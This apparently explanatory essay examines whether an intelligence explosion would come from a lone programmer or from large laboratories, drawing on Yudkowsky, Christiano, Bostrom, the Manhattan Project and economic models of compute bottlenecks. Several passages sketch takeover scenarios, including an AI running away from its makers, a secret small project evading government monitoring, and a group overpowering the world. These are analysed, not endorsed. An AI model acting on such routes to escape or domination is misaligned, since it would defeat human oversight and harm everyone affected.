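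Even if Yudkowsky is right about sudden jumps, they don't have to come from small groups. His examples include the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which two people built with little help, but also the atomic bomb and two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2. When he sketched in 2021 how an AI might run away from its makers, he set the story inside DeepMind, where excited staff give the system ten times as much chip time. In the same comments, he expected the decisive system to come from a project that set out to build general AI, which he thought easier than building it by accident. By then his disagreement with Christiano had become mainly about speed, and Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

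### A breakout game or a big-budget one

Start-ups are an awkward case for Christiano's view because they sometimes beat companies with far more money, and one participant in the discussion asked how he would explain them. One possible answer is that nobody else was working on a successful start-up's problem, and that big surprises are normal where few people are working. The participant objected that almost any success fits this description if the field is defined narrowly enough. When the Wright brothers began, few people had worked on heavier-than-air flight, but many had worked on flight in general, including balloons and airships.

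Another participant suggested counting the start-ups that fail as well as those that succeed. If start-ups as a group returned 100% on investors' money and the rest of the economy 5%, investors would clearly be missing an opportunity. A return of 10% would look like ordinary compensation for risk. This answers the claim that investors are foolish, but it doesn't rule out a small team producing the one success that matters here.

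The same participant had some sympathy for the idea that the first AI to transform the world will resemble a breakout independent video game more than a big-budget one. A few people find a new gimmick that makes a product far more useful, and a handful of game developers can earn tens of millions of dollars that way. A self-driving car company, by contrast, has to spend billions of dollars on engineers and hardware before it has a product, and rivals compete to get the means to build one.

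Three people might write a short program containing the decisive idea for an AI that starts an intelligence explosion, but they would probably not remain a small team. An extra copy of a computer game costs its developer almost nothing to run, because the player supplies the computer. A team that wants a thousand copies of its AI to do research has to pay for the chips. If it shows investors what the AI can do, it will probably get the money and grow.

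A team could avoid this by keeping quiet and needing few chips, as in the scenario in *Foom & Doom 1*, where brain-like AI looks unimpressive until almost the end. Without an earlier, weaker version worth paying for, Christiano's investors have nothing to scale up.

### Einstein and the atom bomb

Yudkowsky seemed to think that a small non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the successor to the Singularity Institute), might beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. This puzzled Hallquist, so he wrote *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* in 2013. He suspected that the belief came partly from a widespread habit of giving individuals too much credit for scientific progress.

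The philosopher Saul Kripke once claimed that he often met people who thought Einstein had invented the atom bomb. Einstein published the relation between mass and energy in 1905, but other physicists had to do a lot of basic science before anyone could conceive of the Manhattan Project. Popular accounts present Thomas Edison as a solitary inventor, but many people worked for him at Menlo Park, and some admirers consider that laboratory, an early industrial research centre, his most important innovation.

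Hallquist thought that large groups had also become more important over the past century. Shared Nobel Prizes have become more common since 1901, even though no more than three people can share one. The prize for the Higgs boson went to two theorists who had predicted the particle decades earlier, and not to any of the many experimenters who confirmed it. Scientific papers with a single author have almost disappeared. Hallquist conceded that some researchers may add names to papers to raise their citation counts, but he saw no similar growth in co-authorship in philosophy, where collaboration has fewer obvious benefits. Statistics on the size of research teams are a more direct test of this trend.

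He guessed that the habit goes back to prehistoric bands, where one person could often make a major advance alone. A commenter objected that evolutionary stories like this are easy to invent for anything. The habit could be real even if the story is wrong.

Even if people overrate individuals, the next important idea could still come from one person. In Hallquist's best example, one man found the relation between mass and energy, and more than 100,000 people later built the bomb. This counts against a programmer doing everything alone, but not against a programmer supplying the idea. Another commenter thought that mathematics depends on lone geniuses much more than science does. If AI's missing piece is an algorithm, the history of mathematics may be a better guide than that of particle physics, where testing an idea can take thousands of people and an enormous machine.

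### Bodies and computing power

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, replied under Hallquist's post with a stronger reason to bet on large organisations. He suspected that the easiest path to human-level AI was to use a lot of staff and computing power to build what he called a "Kludge AI", a clumsy arrangement of parts that works anyway, and let it stumble into improving itself. He pointed out that evolution had produced human intelligence without any philosophical insight, by combining specialised modules, some very general learning algorithms and a lot of computing power.

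He thought Google's co-founder Larry Page was already trying this and would fail. But he believed China, the US National Security Agency, Google or the bank Goldman Sachs might well succeed with the researchers and computers available 35 years later, in about 2048. Hallquist replied that this was his other reason for expecting a large organisation to win, which he had been struggling to put into words.

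Muehlhauser also described how a small group might still get there first. Very good philosophical skill is rare, and he thought large employers did not select for it, partly because they did not know what it looked like. MIRI and its allies might therefore recruit a surprisingly large share of the best people and solve the problem by insight before the crude approach worked. A commenter asked why MIRI would be better than IBM at recognising such people.

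The crude approach produced today's language models more than twenty years before the date Muehlhauser predicted. It is not yet known whether the last step of his prediction, in which the kludge starts improving itself by accident, will happen.

Muehlhauser and Hanson both expect an intelligence explosion to come from a large group, but for different reasons. Hanson thinks it requires thousands of insights, which take many people to supply. Muehlhauser thinks a large organisation could succeed with hardly any insights, because it has the resources to try things until something works. If Muehlhauser is right, a brilliant new idea might be enough for a small team to overtake everyone, whereas on Hanson's view it would do little to help.

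### Bostrom on the size of the project

Bostrom considers several routes to superintelligence besides AI software, such as copying a human brain into a computer or enhancing human intelligence biologically. According to Grace's summary, he expects a project on any route other than AI to be large. He thinks that reaching superintelligence through better human organisations would take much of the world economy. Grace could not see why, and a reader suggested that an entity that complex might need hundreds of millions of people working together.

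How large an organisation AI would take is less clear. If researchers have published most of the insights in papers and shared code, a small team might combine them or add the last one. According to one member of the reading group, Bostrom points out that open publication tends to help small teams more than large ones. A company with thousands of researchers can rediscover much of the published work itself, which a team of three could not do.

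Bostrom also separates the people who build the AI from those who control it. Two thousand engineers might build a system controlled by a board of seven. Or the developer might sell adapted versions to thousands of customers. Grace notes that its AI could then spread over the world while acting for much of society. Someone in the reading group suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 if it had used its few atom bombs without restraint. Grace thought this plausible, but replied that any small group inside the bomb project would have struggled to do the same.

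Size also affects a project's chances of staying independent. Bostrom expects governments to monitor very large projects easily but struggle to trace a small one designed to be secret from the start. If a government discovers a promising small team, it may take over the work and add staff and hardware. Secrecy is therefore more useful to a lone programmer than to a company whose data centres are easy to see.

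Historically, leading technology projects have been a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest competitor. Bostrom and Ord both argue that accelerating progress can turn a short lead into a very large one. One reader asked why a follower with access to the leader's code could not just run it. Another answered that the follower might take a while to accept that its own approach would lose, and that the code might be suited to different hardware from the follower's. A company that copied a lone programmer would face both delays, but it could then run the program on far more chips than the programmer could.

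### Gains of 10,000 and 100 million

In a dissenting view contributed to Grace's reading group, Christiano argued that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage outweighs its smaller size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

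Multiplying $1 billion by 10,000 gives the equivalent of $10 trillion of work. One person with $100,000 starts with a ten-thousandth of the team's budget and so needs a gain 10,000 times as large to reach the same point:

| Starting budget | Output after a 1,000-fold gain | Output after a 10,000-fold gain | Gain needed to reach $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 10,000-fold |
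| $100,000 | $100 million | $1 billion | 100 million-fold |

World output in 2014 was roughly $80 trillion, so $10 trillion was only about an eighth of it. Christiano made this point in the comments, and noted that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. To match world output, the team would need an 80,000-fold gain and the individual an 800-million-fold one.

A reader thought this standard was too strict. A project might need to overpower only some countries' armies, or it might steal wealth faster than the world could create it. Christiano replied that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everyone else. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing the world's. Other readers discussed the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated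 states of millions. Large numbers of local rebels helped the Spaniards, and diseases killed many of their opponents. Someone who can recruit allies doesn't have to supply all the resources, so budgets alone can overstate the gain a small group needs.

Christiano thought a small group could more realistically get ahead if there were a sudden change in which resources mattered. If the ability to do AI research abruptly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. That would help whoever already had the chips and the researchers. A programmer with one rented machine would gain much less, unless nobody else had a program like the one running on it.

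All of these numbers are about winning against the rest of the world, but starting an intelligence explosion takes much less. The programmer needs an AI that improves itself enough in each round to make the next round quicker or more productive. We can't tell from the programmer's budget or the world's output whether such an AI can exist. If the programmer's system became 1,000 times as productive in a month, an intelligence explosion would clearly have begun, but the system would be doing only $100 million worth of work, about as much as a medium-sized company.

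How long the remaining improvement takes depends on the pace of the loop. The team needs a 10,000-fold gain, which is a little over 13 doublings, and the individual needs a 100-million-fold gain, which is a little under 27. At a steady one doubling a month, the team would need about 13 months and the individual about 27. If instead the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, like the rounds in Ord's example, the first 14 would take almost two years and the next 13 about an hour. At that pace, a small starting budget would hardly matter, provided that the AI could keep improving without more chips.

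Copying would undo much of this. If a billion-dollar company gets the programmer's method and gains as much from it, the company's output is again 10,000 times the programmer's. If the method doubled output every month, the programmer would need a head start of more than 13 months just to match the company's output on the day the company started using it.

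## Corporations, governments and research teams as self-improving processes

A company that copies a lone programmer's method can use it to improve itself. Firms and governments used earlier inventions, such as the computer, to improve themselves long before language models existed. Some writers conclude that the intelligence explosion has already begun inside institutions.

### The claim that it has already started

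The LessWrong essay *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* treats an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, along with its staff. Economists model organisations as having preferences, and organisations are often good at getting what they prefer. They can raise money and spend it on computing power, analysts and AI research. The essay concludes that many organisations are already more intelligent than any individual and are working to become more so.

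Muehlhauser told the author that organisations are not versatile enough to count. He said they aren't usually the best at composing music or proving theorems, and that the brains inside them are limited by the size of the skull, while an AI could fill a warehouse. The author replied that an organisation needs only the skills that serve its goals, and that many already use warehouses of computers. This answers the point about size, but buying computers creates a self-reinforcing loop only if each purchase makes the next improvement larger or quicker, and the essay offers no evidence that it does.

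In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tim Tyler thinks any intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, whereas Good's argument begins with an ultraintelligent machine. People and machines together already form such a system, since nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Tyler expects machines to take over the human share of the work gradually, while people review the machines' code less and less often. He therefore sees no reason for a sudden jump when the last person stops contributing.

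Tyler traces the process back to the first brains. He quotes an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every fifteen million years since the Cambrian explosion, while the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two, roughly ten million times as fast. If both belong to one explosion, knowing that it is under way is of very little help in predicting how fast the next stage will be or whether it will start in one place.

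Bostrom calls a group that far outperforms its members a collective superintelligence, but his standard is stricter than Tyler's. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines it as a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many very general fields. Today's corporations and scientific communities are current cognitive systems, so none of them qualifies. Grace's *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes on this part of Bostrom's book, adds that collective superintelligence works best on tasks that people can split up and do in parallel. Bostrom contrasts it with speed superintelligence, which does what a person does but faster, and quality superintelligence, which does intellectual work that people can't do at all in practice.

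### How organisations become more capable

Division of labour lets a group do work that would be too much for any one member. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky's main essay on the subject, accepts that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. One engineer can spend a career on wings while another works only on engines.

An organisation can outlast its members by retaining knowledge. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project*, found that staff turnover in construction at Hanford, the project's plutonium site, averaged 20% a month. At that rate, the site hired the equivalent of a new construction workforce every five months. Building could continue because the drawings, procedures and supervisors' instructions stayed when workers left.

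Reinvested profit can make growth compound. A chip company sells one generation of processors and spends part of the income on designing the next. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) lists Intel among five technology companies that each had an annual research and development budget of more than $10 billion. If, hypothetically, every $10 billion of research brings in $12 billion, the company can spend 20% more on the next round. If the return falls to $9 billion, the research no longer pays for itself.

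Better tools for toolmakers come closest to recursive self-improvement. When Tyler started programming, he wrote everything in machine code, the raw instructions a processor carries out, and spent much of his time squeezing programs into 32 kilobytes of memory. Later programmers wrote in languages closer to English, which programs called compilers translated into machine code. They could use some of the time they saved to write better compilers. Tyler also mentions tools that rearrange existing code to make it easier to maintain.

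Governments fund research that no firm expects to profit from. LIGO, the American observatory for detecting gravitational waves, took 19 years to develop at less than $33 million a year, according to Levin and Maas. Many companies could have afforded that, but they could not have sold the result. Government funding provides weak feedback, however, because the government collects taxes for the next project whether or not the last one succeeded.

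### The Manhattan Project as a worked case

A government can also spend so much that it brings a technology forward by years. Wellerstein writes that in late 1942 the American atomic bomb existed more or less only on paper. Twenty-two months later, the Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people. He estimates that about 485,000 people worked on it before the end of the war, because so many workers left and had to be replaced. The project had working bombs by the summer of 1945.

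The same money would have achieved much less ten years earlier. Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have devoted 40% of its national income to military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Physicists discovered the neutron only in 1932. By 1942, they knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus and release more neutrons, so enough of the right material would sustain a chain reaction. They could also divide the remaining work into separate problems, such as enriching uranium, working the metals and shaping the explosives that would set off the bomb.

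Levin and Maas call this divisibility the "surface area" of a problem. When the surface area is large, a government can hire people to work on all the parts at once, whereas progress on a problem with a small surface area depends on a few people making theoretical discoveries one after another.

Most of that work was industrial. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending at each site up to the end of 1945:

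| Site | Main task | Cost in dollars of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | $390 million |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | $74 million |

Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, had a couple of thousand people at most. This fairly small group was working on a hard intellectual problem, but it could not have built a bomb without material from the two factories, which together cost 21 times as much as Los Alamos.

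Money also saved the Manhattan Project time by letting it try several methods at once. At Oak Ridge, it built three kinds of enrichment plant, spending $512 million on gaseous diffusion, $478 million on electromagnetic separation and $16 million on thermal diffusion. At Hanford, it pursued plutonium as another route to a bomb. Lenfle (2011) uses the project as his case study in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*. A group that could afford only one plant would have had to guess which method would work, and start again if it guessed wrong.

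At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4% of American national income, which Levin and Maas equate to around $80 billion a year in 2020. But spending on AI can come too early. DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at something like human-level AI. Levin and Maas think DARPA had a very primitive understanding of what this would require and wrongly believed the problem was ready for engineers to solve.

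They describe three possibilities for human-level AI. In 2020, they thought the most likely was that more basic research had to come first, after which a crash programme could succeed. The second was that the theory was already good enough and only scale was missing. The third was that one last discovery, needing almost no resources to apply, might suddenly make existing systems far more capable, in which case a crash programme would never have been much use. A lone programmer could make that discovery, although the systems it would improve might belong to large companies.

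Levin and Maas pointed out that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, which they took as evidence that AI was not yet ready for a crash programme. Companies have since spent far more. By the same reasoning, their investors now believe that large-scale engineering will work, though they could be wrong, as DARPA was.

### Why corporations are not superintelligences

If organisations already improve themselves, anyone who expects AI to cause an intelligence explosion needs to explain why organisations haven't caused one. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* raises this question and surveys experiments that compare groups with individuals. Groups usually did better, finishing mazes faster and solving more logic puzzles. Adding members did not always help, though. In a 1952 experiment based on twenty questions, groups of four did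 no better than groups of two.

Yudkowsky argues that corporations are superhuman only at work they can divide among many people. In 2010, for example, a company the size of Microsoft would not have played Go much better than the best Go player it employed. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

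Adding members to a group can bring quickly diminishing returns. In an invented example, each member suggests one strategy, the suggestions score 100 points on average with a standard deviation of 15, and the group always recognises the best one. The best of ten suggestions then scores about 123 on average, the best of a hundred about 138, and the best of a thousand about 149. Real groups do worse, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers don't always recognise the best.

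Large groups are also slow. Grace notes that an employee of the American retailer Target can try to stop a shoplifter as quickly as anyone else could, but only because the company worked out its procedures in advance, perhaps over months or years. No number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. *The UFAI among us*, another LessWrong post, adds that corporations are good at passing information down a hierarchy and poor at passing it up, so an engineer may know that a product will fail long before the directors do.

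The most important limit on a corporation's self-improvement is that it can't change its employees' brains. It can train its best engineer's colleagues but can't make a hundred copies of the engineer. Yudkowsky adds that corporations seldom try even the improvements open to them. Few run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on whether a project will finish on time, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. When companies try to redesign how their people work, they often create more bureaucracy.

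A corporation's goals are unstable too. Its executives may give up profit to avoid being sued personally, and there are limits to what its employees will do to keep it in business. This instability matters most for the separate question of how dangerous an organisation might become, but it can also interrupt growth, since owners may take out the profits that would have paid for the next round of improvement.

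One commenter on the essay about organisations objected that organisations have severe diminishing returns as they grow, and linked to an article on the physicist Geoffrey West's work on cities and companies. Somebody replied, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Other readers noted that cities gain more from size than companies do in West's data. If that carries over to research, it supports Hanson's expectation that many groups will speed up together more than it supports the idea of an intelligence explosion from a single large laboratory.

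Alexander's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) replies to the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued that the real danger was runaway capitalism. Alexander agrees that corporations and future AIs may both pursue a goal while ignoring what people value. But he says this doesn't show that fears of AI are absurd, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants doesn't show that nobody will ever build a fusion plant. Several commenters thought he had misread Chiang, whose subject was capitalism. Alexander's reasoning still applies to the essay on organisations, because the existence of slow self-improving institutions is no evidence against much faster ones.

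### More researchers, less progress from each

The best measurements of how well institutions improve technology come from economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. If 1,000 researchers once produced growth of 2% a year and the same growth now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved. In the industries, products and firms they studied, the number of researchers rose substantially and research productivity fell sharply.

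Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The American economy as a whole shows a similar pattern. Conversable Economist's *Is it getting harder for research to boost productivity* (2020) points out that the number of researchers has multiplied while productivity growth has fluctuated only slightly.

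If chip density doubled every two years for about 45 years, it doubled about 22 times. An 18-fold rise in researchers over that period means that each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would instead take about 14% longer than the one before. If the first took two years, the tenth would take six and a half, and all ten would take about 39 years instead of 20. On these figures, the chip industry looks like a self-improving process that slows down unless it keeps adding researchers.

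The cause of the decline is less certain. Bloom and colleagues show that productivity fell while research effort grew, but that doesn't prove the extra researchers caused the fall. In Grace's reading group, one participant blamed the organisation of science, because scientists can't read or even notice most of what others publish. A physicist in the group thought the easy discoveries had already been made. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, needed little more than a flake and a few wires. Within several years, a publishable experiment could require stacking graphene, boron nitride and more graphene without a short circuit, and then destroying the surface underneath.

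An AI that could read every paper would avoid much of the first problem, but it would still face the harder experiments.

Economists also dispute the measure. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentator asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Going from one million components to two million adds a thousand times as many as going from 1,000 to 2,000, yet Bloom and colleagues count both as one doubling. *Draft for comment*, an essay that explains their paper to non-economists, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that growth can continue as long as research effort rises fast enough to compensate.

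Without AI, countries can train a larger share of their people as researchers, and poorer countries can add many more, but eventually the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population. If research productivity keeps falling, growth will then slow. Institutions that improve themselves by hiring people are therefore unlikely to undergo an intelligence explosion, however large they become.

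### When the researchers are software

An organisation whose researchers are software can add staff by copying them. In the Moore's Law example, suppose AI systems do all the research. Doubling the number of components per chip then doubles the number of researchers that the same number of chips can run. The next doubling needs only 14% more researchers to keep the same pace, but 100% more are available. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes about 14 months and the third about eight. All the doublings after the first, however many there are, take less than three years in total.

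Real chips could not improve like this, because factories take years to build and components can't shrink forever. We also can't infer from Bloom and colleagues' figure for chips how fast ideas for better AI software run out. The example shows only how, with the same decline in research productivity, progress can slow with human researchers and accelerate with artificial ones.

Copying would also remove other limits. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expects that people could edit digital minds easily, that copies could have the same goals, and that some kinds of AI could share memories. A laboratory could run a thousand copies of its best AI researcher and give all of them an improvement that worked in one. Sequential work would also go faster, since electronic components run about ten million times as fast as brain cells. That figure applies only to the components, and an AI researcher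 would still have to wait for slow experiments.

A thousand copies of one system may all make the same mistake, a weakness that a human team does not have. AI Impacts explains that averaging many people's estimates works because their random errors tend to cancel out. In a 1932 experiment, groups solving puzzles mostly rejected suggestions that really were wrong, and the objection usually came from someone other than the person who made the suggestion. A laboratory of identical researchers might lose that check unless it gave them different training, information or roles.

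In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) think that roles and institutions will matter most. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain did not need to understand the economy that the accounts helped to run. AI agents can now copy themselves, divide a task and combine the results. Evans and colleagues therefore expect the next explosion to grow out of billions of people and far more AI agents, and think it will almost certainly not come from a single runaway mind.

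They also report that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, improve partly by simulating a debate between different points of view. This suggests that intelligence benefits from something like an organisation, though a single model can contain the debate and a single owner can run all the agents. In *Ascended Economy* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Alexander took the idea to an extreme he admitted was probably too far, imagining automated companies that keep gathering resources and building, like players in a strategy game.

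Yudkowsky's case for small teams in "Returns on Population" relied heavily on how badly people combine their thinking. Automated researchers would weaken that case, because a large laboratory could add them with far fewer meetings, misunderstandings and rival ambitions than human staff would bring. A lone programmer could use them too, but only as many as a few rented chips could run.

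## Economic models: whether researchers or computing power set the pace

A lone programmer's few chips also limit how many of the AI researchers' ideas the programmer can test. Economic models of AI research estimate how much such a shortage slows progress. Economists built most of these models to find out whether an intelligence explosion could happen at all on a fixed stock of chips, and the models rarely compare small projects with large ones. But each model includes a quantity of compute, so one can run it with a programmer's compute and then a laboratory's and compare the results.

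### The formula and a worked example

In the software loop, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who carry out the next round of research. Each round needs labour, from people or AI systems, and compute to run the experiments. Economists often combine the two with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

R = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

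R is the amount of research done, K is the compute available for experiments and L is labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution is s, and r expresses s in the form the formula uses.

When s is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and a shortage of one caps research however much there is of the other. When s is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for almost none of the other. When s is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Research then has no cap, but adding labour alone brings smaller and smaller gains.

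Suppose a lone programmer has 1 unit of compute and a laboratory has 100,000. Both have 1,000,000 units of labour, and a is 0.5.

| Elasticity s | Programmer's research | Laboratory's research | Laboratory's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 182,000 | 91,000-fold |
| 1 | 1,000 | 316,000 | 316-fold |
| 2 | 250,000 | 433,000 | 1.7-fold |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 0.5, nearly all of the programmer's million researchers are waiting to use the one machine. If it is 2, they can work out most of what they need without the machine, and the laboratory's chips give the laboratory little advantage.

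The example is too favourable to the programmer because it assumes a million units of labour without counting the chips, which AI researchers need too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write labour as H + A × K_inf / c, where H is the number of human researchers, A is the efficiency of the software, K_inf is the compute set aside for running AI systems (inference compute) and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs.

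If each unit of compute comes with ten AI researchers, the laboratory still has a million researchers but the programmer has only ten. At an elasticity of 0.5, the programmer now produces 1.8 units of research and the laboratory 182,000. At an elasticity of 2, they produce 4.3 and 433,000. The laboratory's advantage is 100,000-fold in both cases, because multiplying both inputs by 100,000 multiplies output by 100,000 at any elasticity. Easy substitution therefore narrows the gap only if the programmer can get more research labour without more chips.

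A better algorithm that ran AI researchers 100,000 times as efficiently would give the programmer the million researchers of the first example. A gain that large may be physically possible. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) suppose that the first AI to match the best people will take 10^29 operations to train. They estimate that a human being learns with about 10^24, which is 100,000 times fewer. Their comparison is about training an AI rather than running one, and 10^24 operations is still some fifty times Byrnes's upper figure for a brain-like system. But it does suggest that one very good algorithm could offset a laboratory's whole lead in chips until the laboratory copies it.

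### How high the ceiling might be

If the elasticity is below 1, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers can speed up progress only so far on fixed compute. The research organisation Forethought works out the ceiling in a rough research note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the CES formula with equal weights:

| Elasticity s | Exponent r | Greatest possible speed-up |
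|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2-fold |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6-fold |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32-fold |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024-fold |

Estimates of r for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. With an elasticity of 0.7, one estimate for American manufacturing, progress would never become much more than six times as fast as before, and it would then slow down again as ideas got harder to find.

Forethought thinks AI research has a higher ceiling than manufacturing, because researchers can test an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one, and a washing-machine factory has no similar option. Most of the estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital only about doubled, while an intelligence explosion could multiply it many thousands of times. The estimates measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers surveyed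 was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

A sceptic can answer that efficient software reduces the computing power needed for small experiments but not for the ones that matter, which are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Forethought replies that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of those large experiments, because the biggest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. The note estimates that r is between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will, within a year, produce gains equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

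The note does not discuss small projects, but its formula implies a low limit on their research output, because the ceiling is proportional to compute. With r at −0.2, a programmer with 1 unit of compute could produce at most 32 units of research, even with unlimited labour. A laboratory with 100,000 units each of compute and labour would produce 100,000. The programmer could overtake it through labour alone only if the elasticity of substitution were above about 0.94, near the top of Forethought's preferred range.

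One of Forethought's arguments does favour a small project. There may be several routes to much better AI, and only one of them has to work without many large experiments. A programmer could take that route and ignore the rest, though a laboratory could try them all, as the Manhattan Project did with routes to the bomb.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. In their model, software efficiency A improves at a speed proportional to A^φ × R^λ. The exponent φ (phi) is below 1 if each percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. λ (lambda) is at most 1, and less if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work.

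If the elasticity is above 1, software can improve explosively on a fixed supply of chips, provided φ + λ exceeds 1. If the elasticity is below 1, φ alone has to exceed 1, which would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

The estimates come from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is inferred from how companies respond to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2.6% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.6. The estimate was 2.58 when compute was counted in operations, but −0.10 when it was counted in near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to the company's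 largest training runs. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

The results differ because compute became much cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of an operation falls to a tenth and the largest training run grows 100-fold, a test at nearly full size costs ten times as much. Companies shifted their spending from wages towards compute throughout the period. When compute is measured in operations, this shift suggests that it replaces labour easily, because companies bought more of it as it became cheaper. Measuring it in experiments suggests instead that companies couldn't do without them, because they spent more on experiments even as the price rose.

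Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed. Even the ratio for 2024 is uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to work other than final training runs. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold.

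In the second version of the model, a shortage of experiments hurts a lone programmer who competes with the laboratories at building large models, but hardly affects one whose method works at small scale. A company's near-frontier experiments are large because its own best models are large. A programmer whose complete method took only 10^19 operations could test it at full size 100 times with a budget of 10^21, while a laboratory with 10^27 operations to spend could test a 10^26-operation model only ten times. Whitfill and Wu do not consider such a case, but it follows from the way they count experiments.

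Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume the middle case, an elasticity of 1, and use laboratories' spending to set the weight on compute. About two thirds of research spending goes to compute, which leaves a weight of one third for labour. They find that this adjustment reduces every earlier estimate of the returns to automated research to a third of its value, below the level needed for an explosion.

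The same weights put a lone programmer at a large disadvantage. A thousand times as much labour would yield only ten times as much research. A programmer with a hundred-thousandth of a laboratory's compute would need ten billion times the laboratory's labour to match its research output.

Ho and Whitfill think that economists have learned most of what they can from existing data, and propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how many innovations each produces. They also suggest checking whether software progress comes mostly from laboratories with a lot of compute or repeatedly from the same few researchers. The result would be direct evidence about who is likely to find the next important idea.

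### Better AI researchers, or more of them

Most of these models assume that enough weak researchers can match one great researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

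An intelligence explosion on fixed chips needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Capability gains alone would leave the same few AI researchers to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates how many times capability and efficiency each double when total past research doubles. Progress speeds up only if both figures are above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency only just meets the condition. Both figures were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs based on published evidence. Tadepalli cautions that this share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning everything else in the model.

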